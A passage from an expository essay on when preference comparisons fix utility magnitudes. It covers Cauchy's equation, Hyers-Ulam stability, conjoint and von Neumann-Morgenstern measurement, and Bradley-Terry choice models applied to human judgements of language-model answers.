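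The contradiction uses two copies each of items 1, 2 and 4. A judge who could compare bundles with repeated items, and whose ranking still respected addition, could not hold all four preferences.

### Adding copies

Comparing multiple copies of items also gives information about the ratios of their utilities. Suppose one candidate utility makes b worth 2.5 times as much as a, and another makes it worth 2.9 times as much. Both rank one b above two a's and below three. But two b's tie with five a's under the first utility and beat them by 5.8 to 5 under the second.

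More generally, if n copies of b are at least as good as m copies of a but worse than m + 1 copies of a, then u(b)/u(a) is at least m/n and less than (m + 1)/n. If the true ratio is 2.9, these bounds narrow as follows.

| Copies of b | Most a's they beat | Fewest a's that beat them | Bracket for u(b)/u(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 to 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 2.75 to 3 |
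| 8 | 23 | 24 | 2.875 to 3 |
| 16 | 46 | 47 | 2.875 to 2.9375 |

Each row after the first takes only one new comparison. If eight b's lie between 23 and 24 a's, sixteen b's must lie between 46 and 48, and comparing them with 47 a's completes the row. Ten further comparisons would narrow the bracket about a thousandfold. But the last one would require the judge to weigh 16,384 b's against more than 47,000 a's, and her values would have to remain additive up to those quantities.

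With unlimited copies of items a and b, comparisons narrow the ratio of b's utility to a's to a single number. If two additive utilities gave different ratios, some fraction m/n would lie strictly between the ratios, and the two utilities would rank n copies of b against m copies of a differently. The same is true of every pair of items, so any two additive utilities that fit all the comparisons differ only in their unit. The utility values don't need to fill an interval here, because unlimited copies supply all the fractions we need.

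The bracket also needs an upper end, so we have been assuming that enough a's always outweigh one b, which mathematicians call the Archimedean condition. If b is a correct diagnosis and a is a polite remark, a judge might prefer one correct diagnosis to any number of polite remarks and count remarks only to break ties. Adding the same item to two bundles never changes her preference between them, yet she has no additive utility, because u(b)/u(a) would have to exceed every whole number. She does have an ordinal utility. If a bundle contains n diagnoses and m remarks, n + m/(m + 1) ranks it correctly, because the remarks always add less than one point.

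Even when the comparisons determine the ratio, they do so only because we chose to represent combining items by adding numbers. Reem also treats the equation f(s + t) = f(s)f(t), whose well-behaved positive solutions are exponential functions. We can replace the values 1, 2 and 2.9 from the opening example with the powers of 3 they give, 3, 9 and about 24.2, and multiply the values in a bundle instead of adding them. The first two items together get 27 and still beat the third, and every other comparison comes out as before. But the second item now has three times the value of the first instead of twice. Comparisons between bundles therefore can't determine whether to add or multiply. The judge's data still only rank the bundles, and the magnitudes of the items come from that ranking together with the requirement that values add.

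### Values that almost add up

Real values may add up only roughly, for example because two items do part of the same job. In 1940 Stanisław Ulam asked when a function that nearly satisfies an equation like Cauchy's must lie close to one that satisfies it exactly. Donald Hyers answered a central case the next year. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*, gives his theorem, which for real-valued functions reads: if

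|f(s + t) − f(s) − f(t)| ≤ ε

for all s and t, there is exactly one additive function g with |f(t) − g(t)| ≤ ε for all t. The distance to true additivity is no larger than the error we started with.

Hyers constructed g by doubling. When s = t, f(2t) is within ε of 2f(t), so f(2t)/2 is within ε/2 of f(t). The next doubling changes this estimate by at most ε/4, the one after that by at most ε/8, and so on. The estimates f(2ⁿt)/2ⁿ therefore converge to a limit g(t) that is within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε of f(t). The limit is additive because dividing by 2ⁿ shrinks the error in the equation towards 0. If f is increasing, g cannot decrease, so g(t) = ct.

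Reem notes that the theorem needs only a domain that is closed under addition. The values of bundles with unlimited copies form such a domain, so we can apply the theorem to utilities. Suppose u is additive, v ranks the bundles in the same way, and v(a + b) differs from v(a) + v(b) by at most ε for all bundles a and b. Then v lies within ε of a multiple of u. We can't improve this bound, because if f(t) = t + ε for positive t, then f(s + t) differs from f(s) + f(t) by exactly ε, and f(t) differs from t by exactly ε.

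The theorem constrains v only weakly when u is small. If ε is 1 and the multiple is 1, an item with u = 100 has v between 99 and 101, but an item with u = 1 can have v anywhere between 0 and 2. In the worst case we learn nothing, as with the function t/(t + 1). It is strictly increasing and stays between 0 and 1, so it departs from additivity by at most 1, but the additive function that Hyers's construction gives is 0 everywhere.

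The theorem also does not cover errors that grow with the size of the bundles. Themistocles Rassias extended it to errors of up to a constant times |s|ᵖ + |t|ᵖ, with p at least 0 and less than 1, and found an additive function within a constant times |t|ᵖ of the original function. Later authors extended the result to every p except 1. Unfortunately, p = 1 corresponds to a natural assumption, an error of 1 per cent of the combined value. The function t + 0.01t ln(1 + t) always meets this tolerance, yet its ratio to t grows without limit, so no multiple of t stays within a fixed percentage of it. The ratio grows slowly, however, and when t reaches a million, the function is only about 14 per cent above t.

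If the judge has just one copy of each item, we can't use Hyers's construction, because it requires doubling. A theorem of Kalton and Roberts covers this case. Suppose the empty bundle is worth 0, and the value of two non-overlapping bundles together is always within ε of the sum of their separate values. Then some additive utility is within a fixed multiple of ε on every bundle, however many items there are. Kalton and Roberts showed that a multiple of 44.5 is enough, and others later reduced it to 38.8. *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) lowered it to about 18.71, while the best lower bound is 3. But the theorem requires numerical values for the bundles, and a ranking doesn't provide them. For example, when a judge has one a and one b, the values 1 and 2 fit her ranking, but so do 1 and 100, and both give exactly additive utilities (ε = 0).

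## Which comparisons carry enough structure to fix magnitudes?

If values add, a judge's ranking of bundles with repeated items is enough to fix the ratios of the items' values. More generally, a ranking of combinations can fix magnitudes for their parts if the judge compares enough different combinations and we assume a rule for combining the parts' values. Repeating items is one way to get such combinations, but it often makes little sense, since a second copy of an answer is no use to someone who has read the first. We can also vary the parts of lotteries, exchanges and items with several attributes. Each requires its own conditions on the judge's preferences, and people violate them in different ways.

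### Joining bundles

We measure length by laying rods end to end and weight by putting objects together on one pan of a balance. Theorists call this extensive measurement. In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder gave conditions under which an order and a way of joining things produce numbers that add. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, list a modern version, which for a judge's bundles requires that:

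- her preferences are complete and transitive
- the order and grouping in which we join items make no difference
- joining the same item to two bundles never changes which is better
- two copies of an item are better than one
- enough copies of any item outweigh any other item (the Archimedean condition)
- if a is better than b, some item c is small enough that a is still better than b and c together.

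In the last section we assumed that an additive utility exists. These conditions guarantee that it does. *Construction of Numerical Functions* (Krantz, Luce and colleagues, 1971) builds one by counting copies of a small item. If it takes 500 copies to match b and 200 to match c, then b is worth about 2.5 times as much as c, and this estimate is off by at most one part in 200. A smaller unit gives larger counts, but their ratio hardly changes.

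As in the last section, such counts narrow the ratio of b to c to a single number under any additive utility, so the utility can change only by a positive scale factor. This works even if the judge can't join every pair of items, with one exception. If the best item is too large to join with anything and isn't itself a bundle, we know only that its value exceeds all the others.

People easily violate the third condition. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana may prefer the banana if she already has an apple. Comparisons reveal this diminishing value only when there are several goods. If apple juice is the only good, a judge who always wants more of it meets all the conditions, and the theorem makes ten litres worth ten times as much as one, even if she hardly cares about the tenth litre.

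### Trading off attributes

Nobody can lay sensations end to end, which is one reason the British committee of the 1930s could not agree that psychologists measured anything. Luce and Suppes think the sceptics of that period were right that the methods of physics mostly did not suit psychology, but wrong to conclude that sound psychological measurement was impossible. One alternative is additive conjoint measurement, which uses items that differ in two or more attributes. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits it to Gérard Debreu in 1960 and to Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964.

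Adams and Fagot (1956), in *A Model of Riskless Choice*, had already studied the idea experimentally by having people compare applicants for executive jobs. Each applicant had one of four levels of intelligence and one of four levels of ability to handle people, which makes 16 applicants and 120 pairs. The hypothesis was that an employer gives each level a value and adds the applicant's two values.

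Suppose applicants have test scores instead of levels, and write (60, 40) for someone who scores 60 for intelligence and 40 for handling people. If the employer is indifferent between (60, 40) and (50, 50), then raising intelligence from 50 to 60 is worth as much to her as raising handling people from 40 to 50. If she is also indifferent between (70, 40) and (60, 50), then raising intelligence from 60 to 70 is worth that amount too. The two steps in intelligence therefore have equal value, because each is worth the same step in handling people.

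This works only if her preferences satisfy independence. If two applicants have the same score on one attribute, changing that shared score must not change which of them she prefers. Adams and Fagot illustrate how complementarity breaks this condition. Most people who have a right shoe would rather add a left shoe than a left glove, but if they had a right glove instead, they would rather add the left glove.

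Independence isn't enough when there are only two attributes. In an example from Adams and Fagot, one attribute has levels a, b and c, the other has levels x, y and z, and a person ranks the nine combinations from best to worst as

ax, ay, bx, cx, by, az, bz, cy, cz.

She always prefers a to b to c and x to y to z, so independence holds. Suppose additive values also fit her preferences. She prefers ay to bx, so moving from b to a must add more value than moving from y to x. She prefers bz to cy, so moving from c to b must add more value than moving from z to y. Together, these imply that moving from c to a adds more value than moving from z to x, so she should prefer az to cx. But she prefers cx to az, so no additive values fit.

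The Thomsen condition rules out the corresponding problem with ties. If (x, q) ties with (y, r), and (y, p) ties with (z, q), then (x, p) must tie with (z, r). Additive values guarantee this, because the values of y and q cancel when we add the two equations. If we plot one attribute on each axis and values add, we can stretch and compress the axes until the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. Debreu (1960), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, used Gerhard Thomsen's result about three families of parallel lines, which here are the verticals, the horizontals and the indifference curves. Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, draws on another of Debreu's theorems, which shows that independence and continuity are enough for values to add when at least three attributes matter.

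With few levels, ties may be too rare for the Thomsen condition to help. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components* gives a ranking of a four-by-four grid that satisfies independence, but satisfies the Thomsen condition only because the ties in its premise never occur. Three other ties in the grid imply a fourth, which the ranking contradicts. To avoid testing ever longer chains of this kind, theorists usually assume solvability, which means that if an applicant ranks between two others who differ in only one attribute, some level of that attribute produces an exact tie with her. They also need an Archimedean condition, so that equal steps eventually cover any gap.

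Suppose that u₁ + u₂ and v₁ + v₂ both represent the employer's preferences, and choose the zeros so that all four functions are 0 for some reference applicant. By the uniqueness theorem,

v₁(x) + v₂(y) = F(u₁(x) + u₂(y))

for some increasing F. Setting y to its reference level gives v₁(x) = F(u₁(x)), and setting x to its reference level gives v₂(y) = F(u₂(y)). Hence F(s + t) = F(s) + F(t), which is Cauchy's equation, and F multiplies by a positive constant. If we now let the zeros vary again, v₁ = cu₁ + d₁ and v₂ = cu₂ + d₂. The two attributes share a unit but have separate zeros. It therefore makes sense to ask whether ten more points of intelligence are worth more than ten more points for handling people, but not whether intelligence as a whole is worth more than handling people.

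Gonzales also describes cases between ordinal and cardinal. Suppose intelligence and handling people can each add at most one point to an applicant's value, and the employer prefers anyone with a driving licence to anyone without. The licence must be worth more than 2 points, but it could be worth 3 or 300, because no combination of the other attributes can make up for lacking it.

### Mixing with probabilities

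The judge from the opening section could compare answer B with a coin flip between A and C. Suppose we let her compare it with other gambles too, and she finds B exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. If she values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, then

u(B) = 0.7u(A) + 0.3u(C).

If someone is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 gives u(B) = 0.7. Setting u(A) = 3 and u(C) = 1 instead gives u(B) = 2.4. On either scale, the gap between A and B is three sevenths of the gap between B and C. That excludes the scores (3, 2, 1), which would require indifference at a 50 per cent chance of A, and (100, 2, 1), which would require it at about 1 per cent.

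She never has to report a tie. We can ask whether she prefers B to a 50 per cent chance of A, then 75 per cent if she does, and keep halving the range. Ten answers locate the tie to within a tenth of a percentage point.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a judge ranks all lotteries by average utility. Her preferences over lotteries must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and another is worse. Her preferences must also satisfy independence, which means that if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a lottery that gives P with positive probability p and R otherwise to one that gives Q with probability p and R otherwise.

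The resulting utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If v also ranks lotteries by their averages, we can choose c and d so that v(A) = cu(A) + d and v(C) = cu(C) + d, with c positive because both functions put A above C. The tie then gives

v(B) = 0.7v(A) + 0.3v(C) = c[0.7u(A) + 0.3u(C)] + d = cu(B) + d.

The same argument works for any other outcome, using the probability that produces a tie. The transformation must be positive affine because v has to preserve averages, and we saw that no other kind does.

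In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that many people make in a way no expected utility can represent. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first and the chance of 500 million in the second.

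Let nothing have utility 0 and 500 million have utility 1, and write m for the utility of 100 million. The first choice implies m > 0.10 + 0.89m, so m is greater than 10/11. The second implies 0.10 > 0.11m, so m is less than 10/11. The two choices differ only in what both options pay with an 89 per cent chance, which is 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part shouldn't matter. Leonard Savage, a leading defender of the theory, at first chose as most people do, then decided he had made a mistake and reversed his second choice. But anyone measuring the utilities that people's actual choices reveal has to deal with the choices they make before such reflection.

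A judge may also treat a stated probability as higher or lower than it is. If she treats a 70 per cent chance as 60 per cent, her tie should put B at 0.6, while we would record 0.7. In the 1950s the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to avoid this by finding an event that their subjects considered exactly as likely as not. According to Baccelli and Mongin, coins and ordinary dice did not work, because subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails or odd numbers to even ones. The experimenters eventually used a die with one of two nonsense syllables, ZEJ or ZOJ, on each face. They measured utilities for small sums of money with it, but the data did not settle whether people maximise average utility.

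### Comparing exchanges

We can also compare differences without involving chance. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, imagine a housewife who owns none of six household appliances of about the same price. An experimenter gives her a toaster and a waxer, then offers to exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she exchanges the toaster, we infer that this exchange raises her utility at least as much as the other would have. We could also ask how much she would pay for each exchange. This requires only that she pay more for a larger improvement, so her utility for money need not be linear. Or we could ask directly which difference is larger, as Fishburn (1970) does in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* when he introduces the subject.

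Suppes and Winet need eleven axioms. Some require the items and the differences between them each to form a consistent order. One requires adjacent differences to combine, so that if the gap from a to b is no larger than that from d to e, and the gap from b to c is no larger than that from e to f, then the gap from a to c is no larger than that from d to f. Another is Archimedean. A further axiom requires a midpoint between any two items. Six appliances can't satisfy it, because each midpoint would need further midpoints on both sides. Suppes and Winet expected larger collections to come closer to this ideal.

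Comparisons of differences identify midpoints, which fix a utility up to the choice of zero and unit, that is, up to an affine transformation. If we set one item at 0 and a better one at 1, every utility that represents the differences must put their midpoint at 1/2, and the next two midpoints at 1/4 and 3/4. Any other item between the first two lies between neighbouring marks, so two such utilities can disagree about it by no more than the distance between those marks, which we can make as small as we like by adding more midpoints. Caldini (2022), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, obtains such a utility for alternatives that form a connected and separable space, and shows that it matches definitions by Ragnar Frisch in 1926 and Lloyd Shapley in 1975.

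Suppes and Winet treat the difference between x and y as equal to the difference between y and x. Baccelli and Mongin object that a person would then be indifferent between gaining and losing the same amount. They recommend comparing signed differences instead, with an axiom that reverses the comparison when both exchanges are reversed. If someone would rather exchange a toaster for a waffle iron than a waxer for a blender, we can infer that she would mind exchanging the waffle iron for the toaster more than the blender for the waxer, without forcing her to make either exchange.

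Complementarity is again a problem. When the housewife exchanges the toaster, she chooses a waffle iron and a waxer over a toaster and a blender, so she is comparing bundles of two appliances. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that the method assumes the value of each appliance doesn't depend on the other. If one of the appliances were a mixer, she might turn down the blender because it does some of the same work. The zero stays free because all the bundles have the same size.

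### Cardinal relative to a format

Comparisons between lotteries fix u up to the choice of unit and zero, but the judge has still only ranked the lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin point out that if E is the average utility of a lottery, exp(E) gives the same ranking as E.

Answers A, B and C had utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and on the new scale they have values of about 2.72, 2.01 and 1. The gap between A and B was 43 per cent of the gap between B and C, and is now 69 per cent. The new values still predict every choice correctly if we replace the ordinary average with a weighted geometric mean. For example, 2.72 to the power 0.7 times 1 to the power 0.3 is 2.01, the value of B. Multiplication can replace addition for bundles, as we saw, and the other kinds of comparison also have equivalent rules.

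| What the judge compares | Usual rule | What stays free under it | Equivalent rule for the exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundles | Add the values of the items | Unit | Multiply the values |
| Items with several attributes | Add the values of the attributes | One unit, a zero for each attribute | Multiply the values |
| Lotteries | Average, weighted by probability | Unit and zero | Geometric mean, weighted by probability |
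| Exchanges | Compare differences | Unit and zero | Compare ratios |

Baccelli and Mongin call a utility absolutely cardinal if it is unique up to a positive affine transformation whatever the format, and relatively cardinal if this holds only for a fixed format, such as averaging. All the utilities in this section are at most relatively cardinal. Many economists missed this distinction after von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Paul Samuelson and William Baumol at first condemned the theory because it seemed to bring back the measurable utility that Pareto had discarded. Baumol later wrote of "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

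Baccelli and Mongin think this does not make the magnitudes arbitrary. A utility can represent real differences in preference even if another function could represent the same differences as ratios. The format matters when we use the numbers. If we measure utilities by assuming that the judge averages them, and then average them to predict her choices among lotteries, our predictions agree with her preferences, but they may not if we average the exponentials instead. For example, a lottery with a 65 per cent chance of A and otherwise C has an average exponential of 2.12. The exponential of B's utility is 2.01, so this method would rank the lottery above B, although she prefers B. Someone who plans to average utilities therefore needs utilities measured in the averaging format.

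### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

Lotteries also seem to show how strongly the judge prefers one outcome to another. Suppose she prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y. If she ranks lotteries by average utility, then u(w) + u(z) is greater than u(x) + u(y), so

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern only her preferences between lotteries, not the strength of her preferences between certain outcomes. The utility differences may therefore reflect how she feels about risk, so we can't infer from them that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to that inference in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin agree with them.

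For example, suppose she prefers A to B exactly as strongly as she prefers B to C, so the strengths for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose also that she is cautious and ranks lotteries by the expected value of strength raised to the power 0.515. Since 0.5 to that power is about 0.7, she finds B as good as a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. She satisfies every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, yet B's utility is 0.7 when measured by gambles and would be 0.5 when measured by comparing exchanges.

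Wakker shows how to compare differences using only preferences between bets. Suppose a person prefers a bet that pays $100 if the first of two horses wins and $20 if the second wins to one that pays $60 and $50. When we raise both payments on the first horse by $40, she reverses her preference and chooses $100 and $50 over $140 and $20. The payments on the second horse haven't changed, so the advantage of $100 over $60 must count for more than the advantage of $140 over $100. Wakker proves that if her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, she ranks bets by average utility, using her own probabilities, exactly when no such pair of choices contradicts another, whichever horses they involve. He hopes this will help connect the utility of gambles with strength of preference. But caution would produce the same reversal in someone who valued each extra dollar equally, so Luce and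 Raiffa's objection applies here too.

Allais thought that strength of preference was real and that we should keep it separate from risk. In his view, a reasonable person may care about the average value of a gamble's outcomes, how widely they are spread, and certainty itself. If he is right, people who choose the certain 100 million are not making a mistake, and their choices among gambles needn't reveal a single utility.

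To measure strength of preference with lotteries, we need a further assumption that links them to exchanges: the judge prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y exactly when she prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. We can test this by asking her to make both kinds of comparison. Adams and Fagot recommended treating agreement between utility scales as an empirical hypothesis, since each theory predicts a different kind of choice. Exchanges would be the natural standard for strength, but Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had used them to measure utility differences. If the two methods disagree about B, we should use the lottery value, 0.7, to predict which gambles the judge will take, and the exchange value, 0.5, to say how much better off she is with B than with C.

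## Can inconsistency in human choices reveal how much better one item is?

A judge may choose differently between the same two answers on different days. Earlier we removed such reversals by keeping only her majority choice, which discards how often she chose each answer. If she picks A over B in 99 comparisons out of 100, and B over C in only 60, that might be evidence that A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C.

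Psychologists have built scales of sensation in this way since the work of Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century, and Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied the method to utility. Economists could dismiss a reversal as a mistake, they noted, or count it as indifference, but then people would probably turn out to be indifferent between nearly everything. They wrote P(a, b) for the probability that someone forced to choose between a and b chooses a, and required a utility u to satisfy

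P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

In the last section, a judge compared two exchanges and reported which was the greater improvement. Here she only chooses between two items at a time, and we compare the exchanges ourselves by comparing how often she chooses one item over the other in each pair.

The method fails when a person always makes the same choice between two items. Davidson and Marschak point out that people always take 6 cents over 5 cents, and always take $5,000 over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the method would treat the two gains in utility as equal, which is absurd. An old rule in psychophysics already made an exception for such cases. It counts differences as equal if people notice them equally often, unless they notice them always or never. A person's choices therefore give us only an order if she is perfectly consistent. They may also give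 us distances in utility if she is inconsistent and her errors depend on those distances in a regular way.

### When we know the link function

The simplest regular way is for the probability of a choice to depend only on the difference in utility:

P(a, b) = F(u(a) − u(b)),

where F is strictly increasing. Statisticians call F the link function. Since one of the two items must win, F(−t) = 1 − F(t).

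In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time we see it, and that we choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary independently and are normally distributed with the same spread, F is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve instead.

If we know F, we can invert it to find the utility gap between two items from how often people choose one over the other. Under the logistic link, a frequency of 73.1 per cent means a gap of 1, and 88.1 per cent means a gap of 2. Any other utility that fits the frequencies with the same link must have the same gaps, so it can differ from u only by an added constant. The comparisons then appear to determine even the unit of utility, which comparisons of lotteries and exchanges do not.

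These gaps, however, are measured in units of the judge's own noise. If her utilities and the variation in her impressions both doubled, her choice probabilities would stay the same. A careful judge therefore gets larger gaps than a careless one who has the same values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* illustrates this with an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were the same for everyone. Widening the gap by one step raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for one participant and by 2.70 for another. If we fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these two people separately, the second person's gaps would be six times as large as the first's, but the ratios of gaps within each person's scores would be unaffected.

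### Large gaps depend on the link we assume

Suppose a judge picks A over B 73.1 per cent of the time, and B over C at the same rate. Under the logistic link, A leads B by 1 unit of utility and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2 and she should pick A over C 88.1 per cent of the time. Under the normal link, the figure is about 89.1 per cent. The choice of link hardly matters for gaps of this size. Even if we knew the first two frequencies exactly, we would need around 4,000 comparisons of A with C to put these predictions two standard errors apart.

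If each step has a frequency of 99 per cent, the logistic link puts the odds of her choosing A over C at 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, so she would choose C about once in 10,000 comparisons. Under the normal link, she would choose C about 1.6 times in a million. Both links fit the two steps perfectly, and it would be impractical to repeat the question enough times to find out which is right.

The same problem arises when we turn frequencies into gaps. In this table, the unit for each link is the gap that gives a frequency of 73.1 per cent.

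| How often she picks the better item | Gap under the logistic link | Gap under the normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 88.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 6.0 |

The ratios of the gaps therefore depend on an assumption about the noise. The largest gaps are also the hardest to measure. Estimating the log-odds with a standard error of 0.23 takes about 100 comparisons when one item is chosen 73.1 per cent of the time, but about 200,000 when it is chosen 99.99 per cent of the time.

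Slips also matter most when one item is much better than the other. If the judge presses the wrong button one time in twenty, no item can win more than 95 per cent of the time. Fitting the logistic link without allowing for this will never give a gap larger than 2.94, however much better one item is. The slips in effect change the link from F(t) to 0.05 + 0.9F(t).

We can avoid extreme frequencies by finding items in between. If she always picks A over D, but wavers between A and B, between B and C, and between C and D, we can add the three smaller gaps to estimate the gap between A and D. This uses the link only where the logistic and normal curves nearly agree. The method still assumes that the noise follows the same rule in all three comparisons.

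### When the link is unknown but the same for every pair

We can find a midpoint without knowing the link. If the judge picks a over c exactly as often as she picks c over b, then u(a) − u(c) = u(c) − u(b) for any strictly increasing F. We could then look for the midpoints of the two halves, and so on, as we did with exchanges.

A short proof shows that this fixes the utility up to a unit and a zero. Suppose u with link F, and v with link G, give the same choice probabilities, so that for all items a and b

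F(u(a) − u(b)) = G(v(a) − v(b)),

with both links strictly increasing.

1. If two pairs have the same difference under u, they have the same choice probability, and therefore the same difference under v. So v(a) − v(b) = h(u(a) − u(b)) for some function h, which is strictly increasing because F and G are.
2. Take three items a, b and c, and let s = u(a) − u(b) and t = u(b) − u(c). The difference v(a) − v(c) is the sum of v(a) − v(b) and v(b) − v(c), so h(s + t) = h(s) + h(t).
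3. If the values of u fill an interval, this holds for all positive s and t that fit end to end inside the interval. It is Cauchy's equation, whose only increasing solutions are h(t) = ct with c positive.
4. Holding b fixed gives v(a) = cu(a) + d, where d = v(b) − cu(b).

So v is a positive affine transformation of u. Also, F(t) = G(ct) for every difference t that occurs, so the frequencies determine the shape of the link as well as the utility. The unit is again arbitrary because we no longer know the size of the noise, and a wider link can always offset larger utility gaps. As with lotteries and exchanges, the utility is cardinal only relative to a format, which here is that choice frequencies depend on utility differences.

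The proof assumes that some utility fits. Debreu gave conditions that guarantee one in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, which also dates from 1958. In Davidson and Marschak's summary, there are three:

- If b beats a with probability at least q, and c beats a with probability at most q, some item d beats a with probability exactly q.
- P(a, c) depends continuously on P(a, b) and P(b, c).
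- If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

The last one, the quadruple condition, holds whenever a utility exists, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) and u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d) are the same inequality rearranged. Davidson and Marschak tested strong stochastic transitivity, a consequence of the quadruple condition that involves only three items. Under this condition, if someone picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c more than half the time, she must pick a over c at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices.

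### Why finite sets escape

With only a few items, the order of the frequencies leaves room for many utilities. Suppose a judge picks a over b 80 per cent of the time, b over c 70 per cent and a over c 90 per cent. Let u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0. If the link is unknown, her choices require only that b be closer in utility to c than to a. So u(b) could be 0.1, with a link that gives 70 per cent at a gap of 0.1, 80 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 1. It could also be 0.45, with a link that gives 70 per cent at 0.45, 80 per cent at 0.55 and 90 per cent at 1. The gap between a and b is nine times the gap between b and c in the first case, and only about 1.2 times in the second. (Davidson and Marschak let the middle utility take any value from 0 to 1 in a case like this, but a value above 0.5 would make a's lead over b the smaller one.)

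The proof fails because h is defined only at the few differences that occur. To use Cauchy's equation, we need many differences that fit end to end, and three items give only one instance of it. Adding items quickly narrows the range of possible utilities. Ten items have 45 pairs, and choosing a unit and a zero leaves only eight utilities to constrain with the order of the 45 frequencies. But if no two frequencies are equal, we can still move every utility slightly without changing the order of the differences. Equal frequencies help more, as ties did for bundles. If she picks a over b exactly as often as b over c, then b's utility is halfway between those of a and c.

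A language model's answers to one prompt may not come close to filling an interval of utilities, but we can combine prompts. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes that all prompts share one unknown link. If the data are rich enough, then for any two gaps that fit end to end within the range of the scores, one of them small, some prompt has three answers with those gaps between them, and judges have compared all three pairs. Cauchy's equation then fixes the scores up to one unit for all prompts and a separate zero for each. The prompts share a unit only because they are assumed to share the same noise. If annotators are less consistent about poems than about arithmetic when the gaps in value are the same, no single link fits both kinds of prompt.

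### When the noise varies from pair to pair

Baccelli and Mongin retell a case of this kind that Leonard Savage described in a letter to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and a plain bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he takes the better bicycle over the plain one without hesitation. If he chooses the option he leans towards 51 per cent of the time in each of the first two comparisons, the logistic link predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the plain one only 52 per cent of the time.

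For three items, a strange enough link could still fit if it jumped from 51 per cent at one step to nearly 100 per cent at two. Adding a second pony rules out even that link. Suppose he almost always takes a pony with a saddle over the pony without one, yet wavers between the saddled pony and the plain bicycle. Because he also slightly prefers the bare pony to the bicycle, strong stochastic transitivity requires him to take the saddled pony over the bicycle almost always. He wavers because a pony and a bicycle are hard to compare even when one is much better, whereas the two ponies are easy to compare because they have so much in common.

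If two written answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, a judge may pick the correct one 99 per cent of the time, although she hardly cares about the difference. If one of two long reports contains a dangerous but well-hidden error, she may pick each report half the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the items are close in value from those that are hard because the judge can't easily see the difference, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit treats both as small gaps in value.

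Baccelli and Mongin object, as they did to lotteries, that strength of preference appears nowhere in the conditions on choice frequencies. They add that economists devised these models for people who have no stable ranking or make errors in acting on one, and that it would be odd to credit such people with a ranking of differences. This second point seems too strong, since someone who sometimes misreads an answer can still care more about one improvement than another. But their main objection stands. The claim that people err less when more is at stake for them is a hypothesis about people, and the spelling mistake is a counterexample.

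*Attention Limited Reward Learning* models the problem by letting two further quantities vary with the pair:

log-odds of choosing a over b = default + attention × (u(a) − u(b)).

Attention is a number, zero or higher, that measures how strongly the difference in value affects the judge's decision. The default is any other tendency to pick a, such as liking its format. Suppose the judge picks A over B 73.1 per cent of the time, B over C 73.1 per cent of the time and A over C 88.1 per cent of the time. These frequencies correspond to log-odds of 1, 1 and 2, and each row of this table reproduces them exactly.

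| Utilities of A, B, C | Attention to A–B, B–C, A–C | Defaults for A–B, B–C, A–C |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 100, 2, 1 | 1/98, 1, 2/99 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4 |

The first two rows use the scores we started with. If we rule out defaults but let attention vary, any utilities in the right order fit, so we can learn only the ranking from the frequencies. If we also allow defaults, any utilities fit, including those in the last row, which reverse the ranking. In that row, the judge might favour confident-sounding answers that she would reject on careful reading. The defaults there are additive (2 + 2 = 4), so a Bradley-Terry model fits her choices perfectly and its scores include the bias.

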